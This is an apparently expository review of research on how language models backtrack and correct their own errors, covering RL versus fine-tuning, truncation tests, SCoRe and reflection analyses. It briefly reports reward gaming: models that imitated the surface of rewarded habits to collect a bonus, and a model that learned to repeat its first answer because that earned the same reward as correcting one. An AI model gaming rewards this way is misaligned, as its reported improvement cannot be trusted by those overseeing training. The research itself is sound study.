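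Each branch is a chain of $K$ "diamonds" connected by single edges. A diamond is two points joined by $L$ parallel edges. The model chooses its next edge using only the edge it has just crossed and the direction it was going, so its choice can't depend on its earlier path or on which leaf is the target. Before fine-tuning, it chooses at random among the available edges, including the one it arrived by.

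Each time the model crosses a diamond backwards while retreating from a dead end, one edge continues the retreat and $L$ parallel edges lead forward again. With $L = 5$, it has only a one-in-six chance of continuing back.

Supervised fine-tuning in this setup uses only the shortest paths to the leaves. These paths always go forward, so the model learns to keep going forward with near certainty. They never include a retreat, so the one-in-six chance does not change. Whenever the model turns forward by accident, it now goes all the way back to the dead end.

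The number of steps grows very quickly. By Wei and Kim's formula, a model in a branch with three diamonds and five parallel edges takes an average of about 1,580 steps to get from the dead end to the fork, while a model that never turns around needs 7.

In the RL version, the model explores until it finds the target, and its reward for a path $y$ towards a target $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ reaches } x\} - \beta\,|y|$$

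The first term is 1 if the path reaches the target and 0 otherwise, $|y|$ is the length of the path, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for length. Since the model always continues until it succeeds, the rewards for different paths differ only in the length penalty. Wandering back into a dead end makes a path longer, so RL raises the probability of continuing a retreat.

Wei and Kim prove that, leaving out constant factors, the expected search time is $WK$ after RL, compared with $WL^K$ after fine-tuning on shortest paths. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 diamonds per branch and five parallel edges, RL cut the search time to about 900 steps.

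The imitating model in the proof never sees a backtrack, which corresponds to a warm-up on clean solutions, so the proof doesn't show that RL beats imitation in general. Wei and Kim also prove that fine-tuning on the RL-trained model's traces teaches efficient backtracking, again with a search time of $WK$. Their theory therefore supports putting good backtracks into the training data, whatever their source.

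The exponential gap also depends on the model having no memory. If a program stops the model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction, the search time after imitation falls to $WKL$, so the gap shrinks to a factor of $L$. A real language model can read its earlier attempts, so it should be able to avoid some repetition, though ASTRO's model reached the same wrong answer twice.

The graph also leaves out error detection. At a dead end, the model can only go back, so it doesn't have to recognise that its path has failed. In mathematics, a wrong solution can look much like a right one, and the model has to notice the mistake before it can backtrack. The theory explains how RL can improve what a model does after it backtracks, but not how the model detects that it needs to.

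### What each stage contributes

A warm-up helps most clearly by making backtracking common enough for RL to reward. RL alone doesn't reliably do this. In Jin and colleagues' web-search experiment, RL alone cut the share of attempts that included error recovery from 39.7% to 11.2%. In Cai and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, it gave the models no starting point to improve on. A warm-up also has to teach reasoning that fits the problem, though its examples can have wrong final answers.

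A warm-up may also make the written reasoning matter more to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) scores how much the reasoning affects the final answer. Under RL alone, this score fell from about 0.1 to 0.05. After a warm-up on 64 or more expert traces, it reached about 0.4 by the end of RL.

RL trains a model to backtrack in ways that lead to correct answers. It can move the model away from the search order or the number of retries in its training data. It also changes which habits the model relies on. After Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama warm-up training in four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and checking and weakened the other two.

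RL does not necessarily preserve a model's written comments on its failed attempts. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model would write that a result was too high. Later, it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures, though it may still have been comparing each result with the target.

When Jin and colleagues added a reward bonus for each habit that appeared in an attempt, the share of attempts showing error recovery rose to 86.5%, but the model performed worse than with a reward for correct answers alone. They concluded that the model had learned to imitate the surface of the habits to get the bonus.

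The studies disagree about how many backtracks to show. Cai and colleagues' models did badly on Countdown after training on traces with three backtracks, while Qin and colleagues' model learned from whole searches with many dead ends and reached nearly 70% after RL. The two experiments used very different models and puzzles of unequal difficulty, so the best number for one may not suit the other. Whole searches also vary in length, so a model can't learn from them to stop after a fixed number of failures.

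The benefit of backtracking data also differed between the two studies. In Cai and colleagues' main experiment, the first backtrack raised Countdown scores by 21 to 31 points, but ASTRO beat its control without backtracking by only 2 to 4 points on competition mathematics. Countdown rewards trying many combinations, and every failure is easy to recognise because the result misses the target. Competition problems seldom offer such a simple check, and RL can also raise scores there by improving the first attempt.

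The main reward in all of these experiments depends on the final answer, so RL can reinforce always trying again as well as checking the result.

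## Testing whether the model catches its own mistakes

A model that reaches the right answer may have found its mistake, or it may have just tried again without noticing the mistake. To tell these apart, a tester can give the model a partial solution that stops right after an error and look at what it writes next.

### The truncation test

The tester takes a solution that contains a mistake, cuts it off right after the first wrong step, and has the model continue from there. In the multiplication of 1234 by 5678, the text would stop after the line that adds 9872 and 86380 to get 106252. The model recognizes the error if it points out a mistake in its next line, and it corrects the error if it gives 96252 in the line after that.

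Wu and colleagues score the two separately:

$$\text{recognition rate} = \frac{\text{errors the model calls wrong}}{\text{all errors}}$$

$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{\text{errors it calls wrong and then fixes}}{\text{all errors}}$$

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a similar procedure and distinguishes three outcomes. The model can carry the error through to a wrong answer, correct it, or reach the right answer as if the error were not there, which the researchers call "silent bypass". A silent bypass helps the user, but it doesn't show that the model noticed the error, and it can't be distinguished from a correction by the final answer alone.

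The tester can use both planted errors and errors the model made itself. To collect the model's own errors, the tester has it solve problems and finds the first wrong step in each failed solution. Finding that step requires a reliable check of every step, so this version of the test is easiest to run on arithmetic and small puzzles.

A complete test would also cut short some correct solutions, because a model that calls every line a mistake has a recognition rate of 100%. Wu and colleagues did not count how often their models retracted correct steps. But in their main tests they always took the model's most probable next token, which gives some protection against counting random admissions as recognition. In their multiplication data, the admission of a mistake followed only about one line in fifteen, so a model that had learned just this frequency would never have written it.

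### The Berkeley experiment

Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained three small models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B) on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. For each task, they trained one version of each model on clean solutions and another on a mix in which 20% of solutions contained one to four errors planted at random places. They masked the incorrect steps during training.

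The researchers read the mistakes of models trained on clean multiplications and wrote a program to plant similar errors. Half of its errors in addition steps were missing or extra carries. The rest changed one or two digits or shifted the result by a small amount. The clean Sudoku solutions fill a cell only when it has one possible digit left. Half of the planted Sudoku errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had several possible digits.

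Training with planted errors raised accuracy on 1,000 new multiplication problems by less than 5 percentage points for every model. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma.

The truncation test shows why the gains were so small. The table gives the rates Wu and colleagues report for the models trained with planted errors.

| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors (%) | Own errors (%) |
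|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognition | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen, multiplication | Correction | 99 | 40 |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognition | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognition | 83 | 20 |

The models did learn to detect something, because no rule about where admissions of error usually appear would produce such high rates for planted errors. However, most of this ability did not carry over to the models' own errors. The best results on those were Qwen's in multiplication, and even there it fixed only about half of the errors it recognized.

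Qwen's accuracy on multiplication had little room to rise. After training on clean solutions, it already solved 92% of the problems, so fixing 40% of the remaining failures would add only about three points. Llama solved 2.0% and had plenty of room to improve.

The errors treated as the model's own came from the version trained on clean solutions, not the version under test. The two versions share a base model and should make similar mistakes, but the tested model might not have made every one of these. In Sudoku, the scoring also counts placing a digit too early as an error, even if the digit is right. Such a move breaks no rule of the puzzle, so a model has less reason to retract it, which could explain some of Qwen's fall from 94% to 8%.

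Wu and colleagues tried giving extra weight to the admission and the correction during training and using more random sampling during the test, but these changes made little difference. With more randomness, Llama recognized more multiplication errors but still couldn't correct them.

### Why covering the errors was not enough

To check whether the planted errors were the kind models actually make, Wu and colleagues collected 100 multiplications in which a model had made a calculation error. They ran their error program 10,000 times from the point just before each mistake. It produced the model's exact wrong line at least once for 95.3% of Qwen's errors, 99.0% of Gemma's and 96.0% of Llama's.

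This result is weaker than it sounds, because one match in 10,000 tries is enough. Suppose a model gets one digit wrong in a five-digit product. The program changes a single random digit in at least a quarter of such steps, choosing among five positions and nine wrong digits, so it should produce that exact error about 56 times or more in 10,000 tries. During training, a model never sees thousands of wrong versions of the same line. High coverage means that the model's own errors resemble planted ones, but the model may not have practised on those exact errors.

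Wu and colleagues also measured how much probability the program gave to each of the models' own errors. The probability was above 15% for 70% of Qwen's errors but only 30% of Gemma's. Qwen also kept much more of its recognition rate than Gemma did, so a closer match between the program's errors and the model's own may help, though this compares only two models. The coverage test used only multiplication, so it doesn't cover the steepest drop, which was in Sudoku.

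Planted errors still differ from the model's own errors in where they occur. The program plants errors at random, usually in steps the model can do, whereas the model's own errors occur in steps it can't do reliably.

The pattern in the table would appear if the model checked its work by recalculating the last line and comparing the results. When the data builder has planted 106252, the model gets 96252, and the mismatch reveals the error. When the wrong number is the model's own, the model is likely to get the same number again and miss the error. Training on planted errors would reward this check because it nearly always works on them. The experiment doesn't establish that the models check this way. One test would be to plant a different wrong number at the steps where a model fails. If the model catches those errors but misses its own, the difficulty of the steps can't fully explain the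 misses.

The same idea would explain why the models sometimes wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeated the same wrong line. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model still assigned the highest probability to the wrong line. They also speculate that a model may learn one process for calculating a step and another for checking it, without learning to use the check to change the calculation.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how often models repeat their original error, so the rate is unclear. According to the results section, Qwen repeats the original error in 25% of the multiplications it fails to correct. According to the discussion, models that recognize an error without correcting it almost always repeat it.

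Out of 100 of its own multiplication errors, Qwen recognizes 78 and corrects 40. Of the 60 it leaves uncorrected, it recognized 38. If it repeats the error in 25% of the 60, that makes 15 repeats, or about 39% of the 38. Repeats would have to make up close to 63% of the 60 for Qwen to "almost always" repeat an error it recognized but failed to correct. That claim may fit the other models or Sudoku better, but it does not fit Qwen's multiplication results.

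The training was also short, at 10,000 updates of four examples each. Ye and colleagues got much better results with retry data when they used it throughout pretraining. The Berkeley experiment is therefore good evidence against brief fine-tuning on planted errors, but weaker evidence against planting errors in general.

### Errors in someone else's text

A model could miss a mistake because it can't see it, or because it doesn't look for mistakes in its own answers. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these by putting the same wrong text in two places. In one condition the error is in the user's message, and in the other it is at the start of the model's own reply. A simple example is the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui defines the blind spot as

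$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{model}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

where $A_{\text{model}}$ is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own reply, and $A_{\text{user}}$ is the same share after an error in the user's message. A value of 0 means that the model does equally well in both places, and a value of 1 means that it never recovers from errors in its own reply.

Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy on three sets of questions.

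| Position of the error | Trivial questions (%) | Grade-school math, planted errors (%) | Harder math, errors by another model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| In the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

These models could evidently correct most of the errors but often didn't when the errors were in their own replies. Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. In five common fine-tuning sets, the median example contains no words like "wait" or "however", while in two sets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. The reasoning models that Tsui tested had little or no blind spot.

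Adding the word "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. But Tsui added it only after wrong answers, so its effect on correct answers is unknown.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short traces written by reasoning models also helped. Tsui found that it cut the model's blind spot by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematical errors even though almost none of the traces were about mathematics. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while its accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The blind spot is calculated from the ratio of these two accuracies, so the decline in the second made the blind spot look smaller. Without that decline, the remaining blind spot on these problems would be 44% instead of 35%, but most of the improvement is real. The traces were distilled rather than spliced,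 so the experiment supports training on corrections in general.

The results are much worse when the errors are the model's own. Tsui showed each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters mistakes it had made and left uncorrected, presented as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

This sample leaves out mistakes the models had already fixed, so the remaining errors are hard for them. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on how many errors the models had the knowledge to catch. But the contrast with planted errors is large, and it agrees with the Berkeley results. For many of a model's own errors, a reminder to check for mistakes may not be enough, because the model can't detect the error even in someone else's text.

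### More attempts at the same success rate

Researchers can make a model go wrong by planting an error in its text or by activation steering. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations while it writes, which pushes the answer towards an unrelated topic. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that models sometimes recover from this. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B is asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards human body positions. It starts to describe standing, sitting and lying, then writes that it has made a mistake and returns to probability.

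Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers, and about half of the restarts improved the answer. Smaller models, including Llama-3.1-8B, restarted in at most 1.2% of theirs.

McKenzie and colleagues then tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B to do this. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that start off topic, admit it, and then answer the question. One answer about adding fractions begins with Roman aqueducts. They mixed these self-corrections with ordinary answers, varying their share of the data from 10% to 90%, and masked the off-topic text during training. They tested each version on about 1,400 steered answers.

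The more self-corrections the data contained, the more often the model restarted. The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat, so the model improved more answers only because it restarted more often.

McKenzie and colleagues offer two explanations. The training may have taught the model the form of self-correction but not the ability to correct its mistakes. Or the steering, which continues after the restart, may limit how good the second attempt can be.

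Another of their experiments makes the second explanation plausible. They took off-topic openings that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering and let the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Steering clearly impairs correction in the large model, and it could do the same in the small one. The small model had also trained on good answers to the test questions, so it probably didn't lack the knowledge to answer them.

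The flat success rate therefore doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model was only imitating, but it does mean that a rise in self-corrections shouldn't count as evidence of better ones. A prompt can cause such a rise without any training. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, its restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, while the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. They tested only one way of fine-tuning and suggest that training a model while the steering is active might work better.

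### SCoRe: rewarding corrections of the model's own answers

If planted errors differ too much from a model's own, the obvious remedy is to train the model on its own errors. SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind, was an early attempt to do this with reinforcement learning. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They have a model answer a problem, then tell it that there might be an error and ask for a corrected solution. They use the same instruction whether or not the first answer was right.

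They first tried ordinary fine-tuning. They collected wrong answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash and paired each with a correct answer to the same problem, much like a spliced trace. The table shows the results on 500 problems from MATH.

| Training | First answer right (%) | Second answer right (%) | Wrong answers made right (%) | Right answers made wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
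| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Wrong–right and right–right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning on pairs of a wrong answer and its correction mostly taught the model to keep its first answer. The model changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones than before, but it corrected hardly any more of its wrong answers. When Kumar and colleagues added pairs in which both answers were right, the model's second answers were no better or worse than its first.

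During fine-tuning, the model got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model but worse at correcting the answers it was now writing itself. The training errors were the model's own when training began, but its errors changed as it learned. Real failures that are collected only once can therefore stop matching the errors the model makes.

Testing a model on a fixed set of errors can give a misleading picture of how well it corrects its own. When Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older model, it scored 59.8% after fine-tuning on pairs and 60.6% after SCoRe, so the two methods looked equally good. On HumanEval, where each model had to correct its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second after fine-tuning on pairs, but rose from 52.4% to 64.6% after SCoRe.

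SCoRe avoids training on mistakes the model no longer makes, because the model keeps writing new first answers during RL. But rewarding only the correctness of the second answer did not teach the model to correct itself. It learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which earns the same reward as correcting a mistake.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalizes the model for changing how it writes the first, which leaves it with mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of

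$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, fixing a wrong answer earns 2 extra points, spoiling a right one costs 2, and repeating an answer earns nothing. Without the first stage, the gain from first to second answer on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6.

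SCoRe's 4.4-point gain on MATH is weaker evidence of error correction than it appears. On 500 problems, SCoRe turned 29 wrong answers into right ones, while fine-tuning on pairs corrected 27. SCoRe gained more mainly because it changed only 7 right answers to wrong ones, compared with 18 for fine-tuning. Because SCoRe had fewer wrong first answers, its correction rate was somewhat higher than fine-tuning's rate of about 11%, but still only 14.5%.

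The difference was much bigger on HumanEval, where SCoRe fixed 15.2% of all the problems and the model fine-tuned on pairs fixed 4.3%. In both tests, though, the instruction suggested that the answer might be wrong, so the experiments don't show whether the model would have questioned its answer without it.

### Continuing from real failures

*Reflective Recovery* uses the model's own errors without RL. The researchers had a distilled reasoning model attempt about 3,000 difficult math problems eight times each. They cut off each failed attempt halfway, sampled five new continuations from that point, and kept those that ended in the right answer. They then compared fine-tuning on these traces with fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary correct solutions.

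| Model and test | Before training (%) | Correct solutions (%) | *Reflective Recovery* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 56.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 37.5 |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 45.3 |

The recovery data did slightly better in every comparison. Some of the advantage may come from the choice of problems. The recovery data includes only problems the model has failed at least once, whereas a collection of correct solutions also covers many problems the model always gets right. A control using correct solutions to only the failed problems would separate the effect of problem choice from the effect of training on recoveries.

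The researchers also argue that recovery data keeps helping as the dataset grows, while correct solutions stop helping. When the data grew from 8,000 to 10,000 examples, the 7B model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 35.3% to 30.0% with correct solutions. But it also fell with only the first round of recoveries, from 40.0% to 33.3%. The score improved, to 43.3%, only when they added recoveries from attempts that had failed a second time.

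The method does not locate the mistake, which may come long before the halfway point or after it. If it comes after, the model trains on a continuation with nothing to correct. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), researchers cut failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the examples they show, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but from some point on its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. Keeping only successful continuations therefore favours attempts that had not yet gone badly wrong at the halfway point.

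*Reflective Recovery* uses phrase counts as evidence that its model detects errors. On AIME 2024, the model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 60 and 29 for the model trained on correct solutions. These counts can't show whether the model detected errors or only imitated the wording of its training data. A truncation test on the model's own errors would be much more informative.

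RL can also start from real failures. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at least 121 times in 128 attempts. They took one failed attempt at each problem and cut it off at a point from which the model succeeded about half the time. RL from these points raised average accuracy on five math tests from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary RL on the same problems raised it to only 40.7%.

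The trained model recovered better from wrong openings but gained less than before from correct ones. It had apparently become more likely to abandon earlier work, even when that work was good. Testing with correct openings can reveal this problem, so the truncation test should include them too.

RL on planted errors has had mixed results. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models trained by RL with synthetic errors in the conversation were 43% more accurate, in relative terms, than models trained by ordinary RL when they had to answer after a wrong answer of their own. The gains did not necessarily carry over to self-correction over several turns, since a model can learn to ignore a wrong answer in front of it without learning to find a mistake it has just made.

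### Larger models and harder problems

The Berkeley models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their tasks are narrow. Multiplication is an especially hard case for self-checking, since checking a line takes about as much work as calculating it. So Wu and colleagues added Sudoku, where a player can check a move just by looking at the row, column and box. For two of the three models, accuracy improved more on Sudoku than on multiplication, but Qwen was much worse at recognizing its own errors on Sudoku.

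Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, ran related tests on ordinary math problems with three Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Two stronger models marked the first mistake in each failed solution. Qiu and Agarwal then cut off 50 of each model's failed solutions just after the mistake and let the same model continue in its reasoning mode. The models reached a valid solution 48.5%, 66.0% and 63.0% of the time, from smallest to largest. They often recovered from their own errors, which the Berkeley models mostly could not do.

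The models were much worse at saying whether there was an error. In a separate test, Qiu and Agarwal gave each model 200 pairs of openings, one cut before the mistake and one after it, and asked whether each was correct so far. Even when shown a full solution to the problem, the models flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty openings. They judged both openings correctly in 6.5% to 13.0% of pairs. A model that flagged 20% of all openings at random would get 16% of pairs right. Some answers were unreadable and counted as wrong, which lowers the scores, but there is little sign that the models reliably recognized errors.

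Models like these may often recover from mistakes even if they rarely recognize them. They may solve the problem again by another route, or fix the mistake as they continue without being able to point it out when asked. Qiu and Agarwal tried several versions of training the 4B and 8B models on verified corrections of their own errors, and none improved recovery from wrong openings. Larger amounts of this data sometimes lowered accuracy on other problems.

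Tests on still larger models have mostly used planted errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) places false arithmetic, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's chain of thought and checks both the reasoning that follows and the final answer. In Tsui's tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning traces solved 91.6% of grade-school problems when the error was planted in its own reply, slightly more than when it was in the user's message. The small models did far worse. But success on planted errors may not carry over to a model's own mistakes, since Qwen corrected 99% of planted errors in multiplication and only 40% of its own. Outsiders can't write the beginning of the reply for most commercial models, so the developers are in the best position to run the truncation test on them.

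## Testing whether reflection changes the answer

The truncation test requires someone to write the beginning of the model's reply, but a simpler test needs only a finished chain of thought. The tester lists every answer the model reaches along the way, called candidate answers, and checks whether each is right. If a model writes "Wait", works for another page and then gives the same answer, the reflection made no difference to the user.

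Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, applied this test on a large scale. They use a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to read the chain of thought line by line and record a candidate answer wherever a line answers the question or leaves only a trivial step to the answer. If the problem asks for the remainder when N is divided by 1,000, for example, a line saying that N is 2016 gives the candidate 16. The language model doesn't have to solve the problem itself. The researchers count everything between two neighbouring candidates as a reflection, whether or not it contains words of doubt. A program then compares each candidate with the known answer and sorts the reflections into five types.

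| Answer before | Answer after | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | None |
| Right | Wrong | None |

ASTRO's published outputs contain both corrective and confirmatory reflections. In the coffee-shop problem, the model changes its answer from 237.84 minutes to 204, which is corrective. In the sum-of-squares problem, the model throws out all its work but reaches 242 again, so the reflection counts as confirmatory.

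### What happens after the first answer

Kang and colleagues tested eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions, more than half of them for problems from AIME 2024 and 2025.

Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and for most models less than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens and raised its average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes similar results from an earlier, 2025 study of models like o1. The first solution was right in over 92% of cases, while later solutions used about 40% of the tokens.

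The models also reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidate answers per solution on MATH-500, where it was nearly always right, and 3.7 on the much harder AIME 2025.

To check the extraction, four people looked at 426 candidates from 100 solutions and accepted 94%. They saw only lines that the language model had picked out, so their check doesn't show how many candidates the model missed. However, two extraction models and two prompts put the first candidate at similar points in the text.

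### What models learn from longer reflections

Kang and colleagues then asked what reflection contributes as training data. They took solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared as a candidate more than six times. They cut each solution at each of its first six candidates and had the model that wrote it add a closing answer. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Because longer traces use more tokens, the set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 problems, while the set cut at the sixth covered only 3,405.

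They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. With Qwen3-8B's solutions, the models trained on traces cut at the sixth candidate scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points, and the reflections that followed added 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from better first answers.

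So the models trained on more reflection got better at solving problems on the first try but hardly any better at repairing their answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that first tries improved because the longer traces show several ways to solve the same problem. The models also had little chance to learn repair from the training sets. Even the traces cut at the first candidate answer ended in correct answers, so the first answer must have been right in nearly every trace.

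Reinforcement learning (RL) also improved first answers much more than it improved reflection. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after RL. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection rose by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

Another experiment varied the number of corrections directly. For each of about 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues found one Qwen3-8B solution with at least one corrective reflection and another in which every candidate was right. They built five training sets from these problems, varying only the share of problems that used the solution with a correction. The table shows how often the trained models followed a wrong candidate with a right one, and their overall accuracy.

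| Training solutions with a correction (%) | Llama: wrong, then right (%) | Llama: accuracy (%) | Qwen: wrong, then right (%) | Qwen: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 44.1 |
| 25 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 4.6 | 44.8 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 43.1 |
| 75 | 5.0 | 25.6 | 4.3 | 44.4 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 26.6 | 3.6 | 44.1 |

Training on corrections made no visible difference to how often the models corrected themselves. This is bad news for builders of spliced traces.

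The experiment isn't a direct test of their method, though. Kang and colleagues selected or cut real model output; they didn't plant errors or join failed attempts to separate solutions. A solution with one correction may also contain several confirmations, so the sets may have differed less than the percentages suggest. Kang and colleagues also didn't run RL after the fine-tuning, whereas ASTRO's advantage on AIME appeared only after RL.

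The rates of 4% to 6% also understate how often a model eventually fixes a wrong answer, because they count each pair of neighbouring candidates separately. A model that states a wrong answer four times before fixing it adds three failures and one success. If each new candidate had an independent 5% chance of being right, a model that wrote five more candidates after a wrong answer would fix it about 23% of the time.

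The same split into first and later answers could be applied to ASTRO and its control without backtracking. This would show whether ASTRO's lead of 2 to 4 points comes from repairing wrong answers or from getting more first answers right.

### How many answers could reflection have fixed?

A right answer can't be corrected, so the share of corrective reflections will be small for any model that usually gets the answer right first. That share can be misleading. On the 500 MATH problems, Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong on 39 and its final answer on 13, so reflection fixed at least 26, which is two thirds of the wrong first answers. But the model wrote about 2,970 reflections, nearly six per solution, and 26 is less than 1% of that total.

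The table gives the same calculation for all five benchmarks, using the accuracies Kang and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B. The net repair rate is the rise in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which they stopped the model as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer.

| Benchmark | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Net repair rate (%) | Points lost by stopping at the first answer |
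|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 2 | 4.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 9 | 5.8 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 14 | 3.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 28 | 3.3 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67 | 3.0 |

Some of the repairs on the last two benchmarks are probably not real. Human checkers rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates. If the extractor picks up only half of a two-part answer, the program marks it wrong, and the full answer that follows looks like a correction. Stopping early lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.0 points, less than the 5.2 points reflection had seemed to add.

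On the two AIME sets, stopping early lost more points than reflection had seemed to add, possibly because the detector sometimes stopped the model before it had a real answer. Kang and colleagues also trained a second small model to predict which problems needed more reflection, and let those run to the third candidate. That reduced the average loss from 3.8 to 2.9 points, with 24.5% fewer tokens than the full solutions, but the loss on AIME 2025 was still 5.0 points. Reflection after the first answer is therefore wasteful on average, but skipping it on hard problems loses points.

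A fairer test of correction uses problems that models often get wrong at first. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 400 rebus puzzles, in which the shape, position or sound of written characters stands for a word or phrase. It compared the first and final answers of eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max. The models corrected 3.1% to 22.8% of their wrong first answers and replaced 0% to 11.1% of their right ones with wrong ones. Accuracy rose for every model, by 0.6 to 11.4 points.

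These models had many mistakes to fix but left most of them uncorrected. The comparison covers only puzzles for which Guo and colleagues could identify both a first and a final answer, which can be an unrepresentative sample. Doubao 2.1 Pro got 86.4% of these puzzles right but only 41.2% of the full set. Some models also show very little of their reasoning. GPT-5.5 showed an average of 154 characters per puzzle, so it could have considered and rejected other answers in reasoning it didn't show.

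Guo and colleagues also found that in 33% to 67% of the chains of thought where a model explicitly identified a conflict between its answer and the clues, it made no effective revision afterwards. Some models found a better answer or better evidence and then dropped it. Doubao dropped 653 of the 1,084 improvements it found.

The gap between checking and fixing also appears outside puzzles. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The models tried to verify their finished work 99.5% of the time, but they missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they detected.

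### Repairs before the first answer

The candidate-answer test can't detect a mistake that the model fixes before it reaches any answer. If a model multiplying 1234 by 5678 corrects an intermediate result from 106252 to 96252, its first candidate answer can still be right, and the test counts the model as right on the first try. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote about 12,000 tokens before its first candidate, so it could have fixed many mistakes by then.

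*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) split each chain of thought into short steps and drew a graph of how the steps relate, with labels such as "this step follows from that one" or "this step contradicts or corrects that one". Four of the researchers annotated 31 chains by hand, and Gemini models then annotated 1,260 more, which contained about 248,000 steps. These chains came from five models working on competition mathematics, science questions and debate topics.

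On average, the reasoning models checked individual steps 19.1 times per chain and the final answer 6.1 times. In one chemistry problem, a model calculated the mass of a group of atoms as 16 + 13, then changed it to 16 + 29 = 45 before using it.

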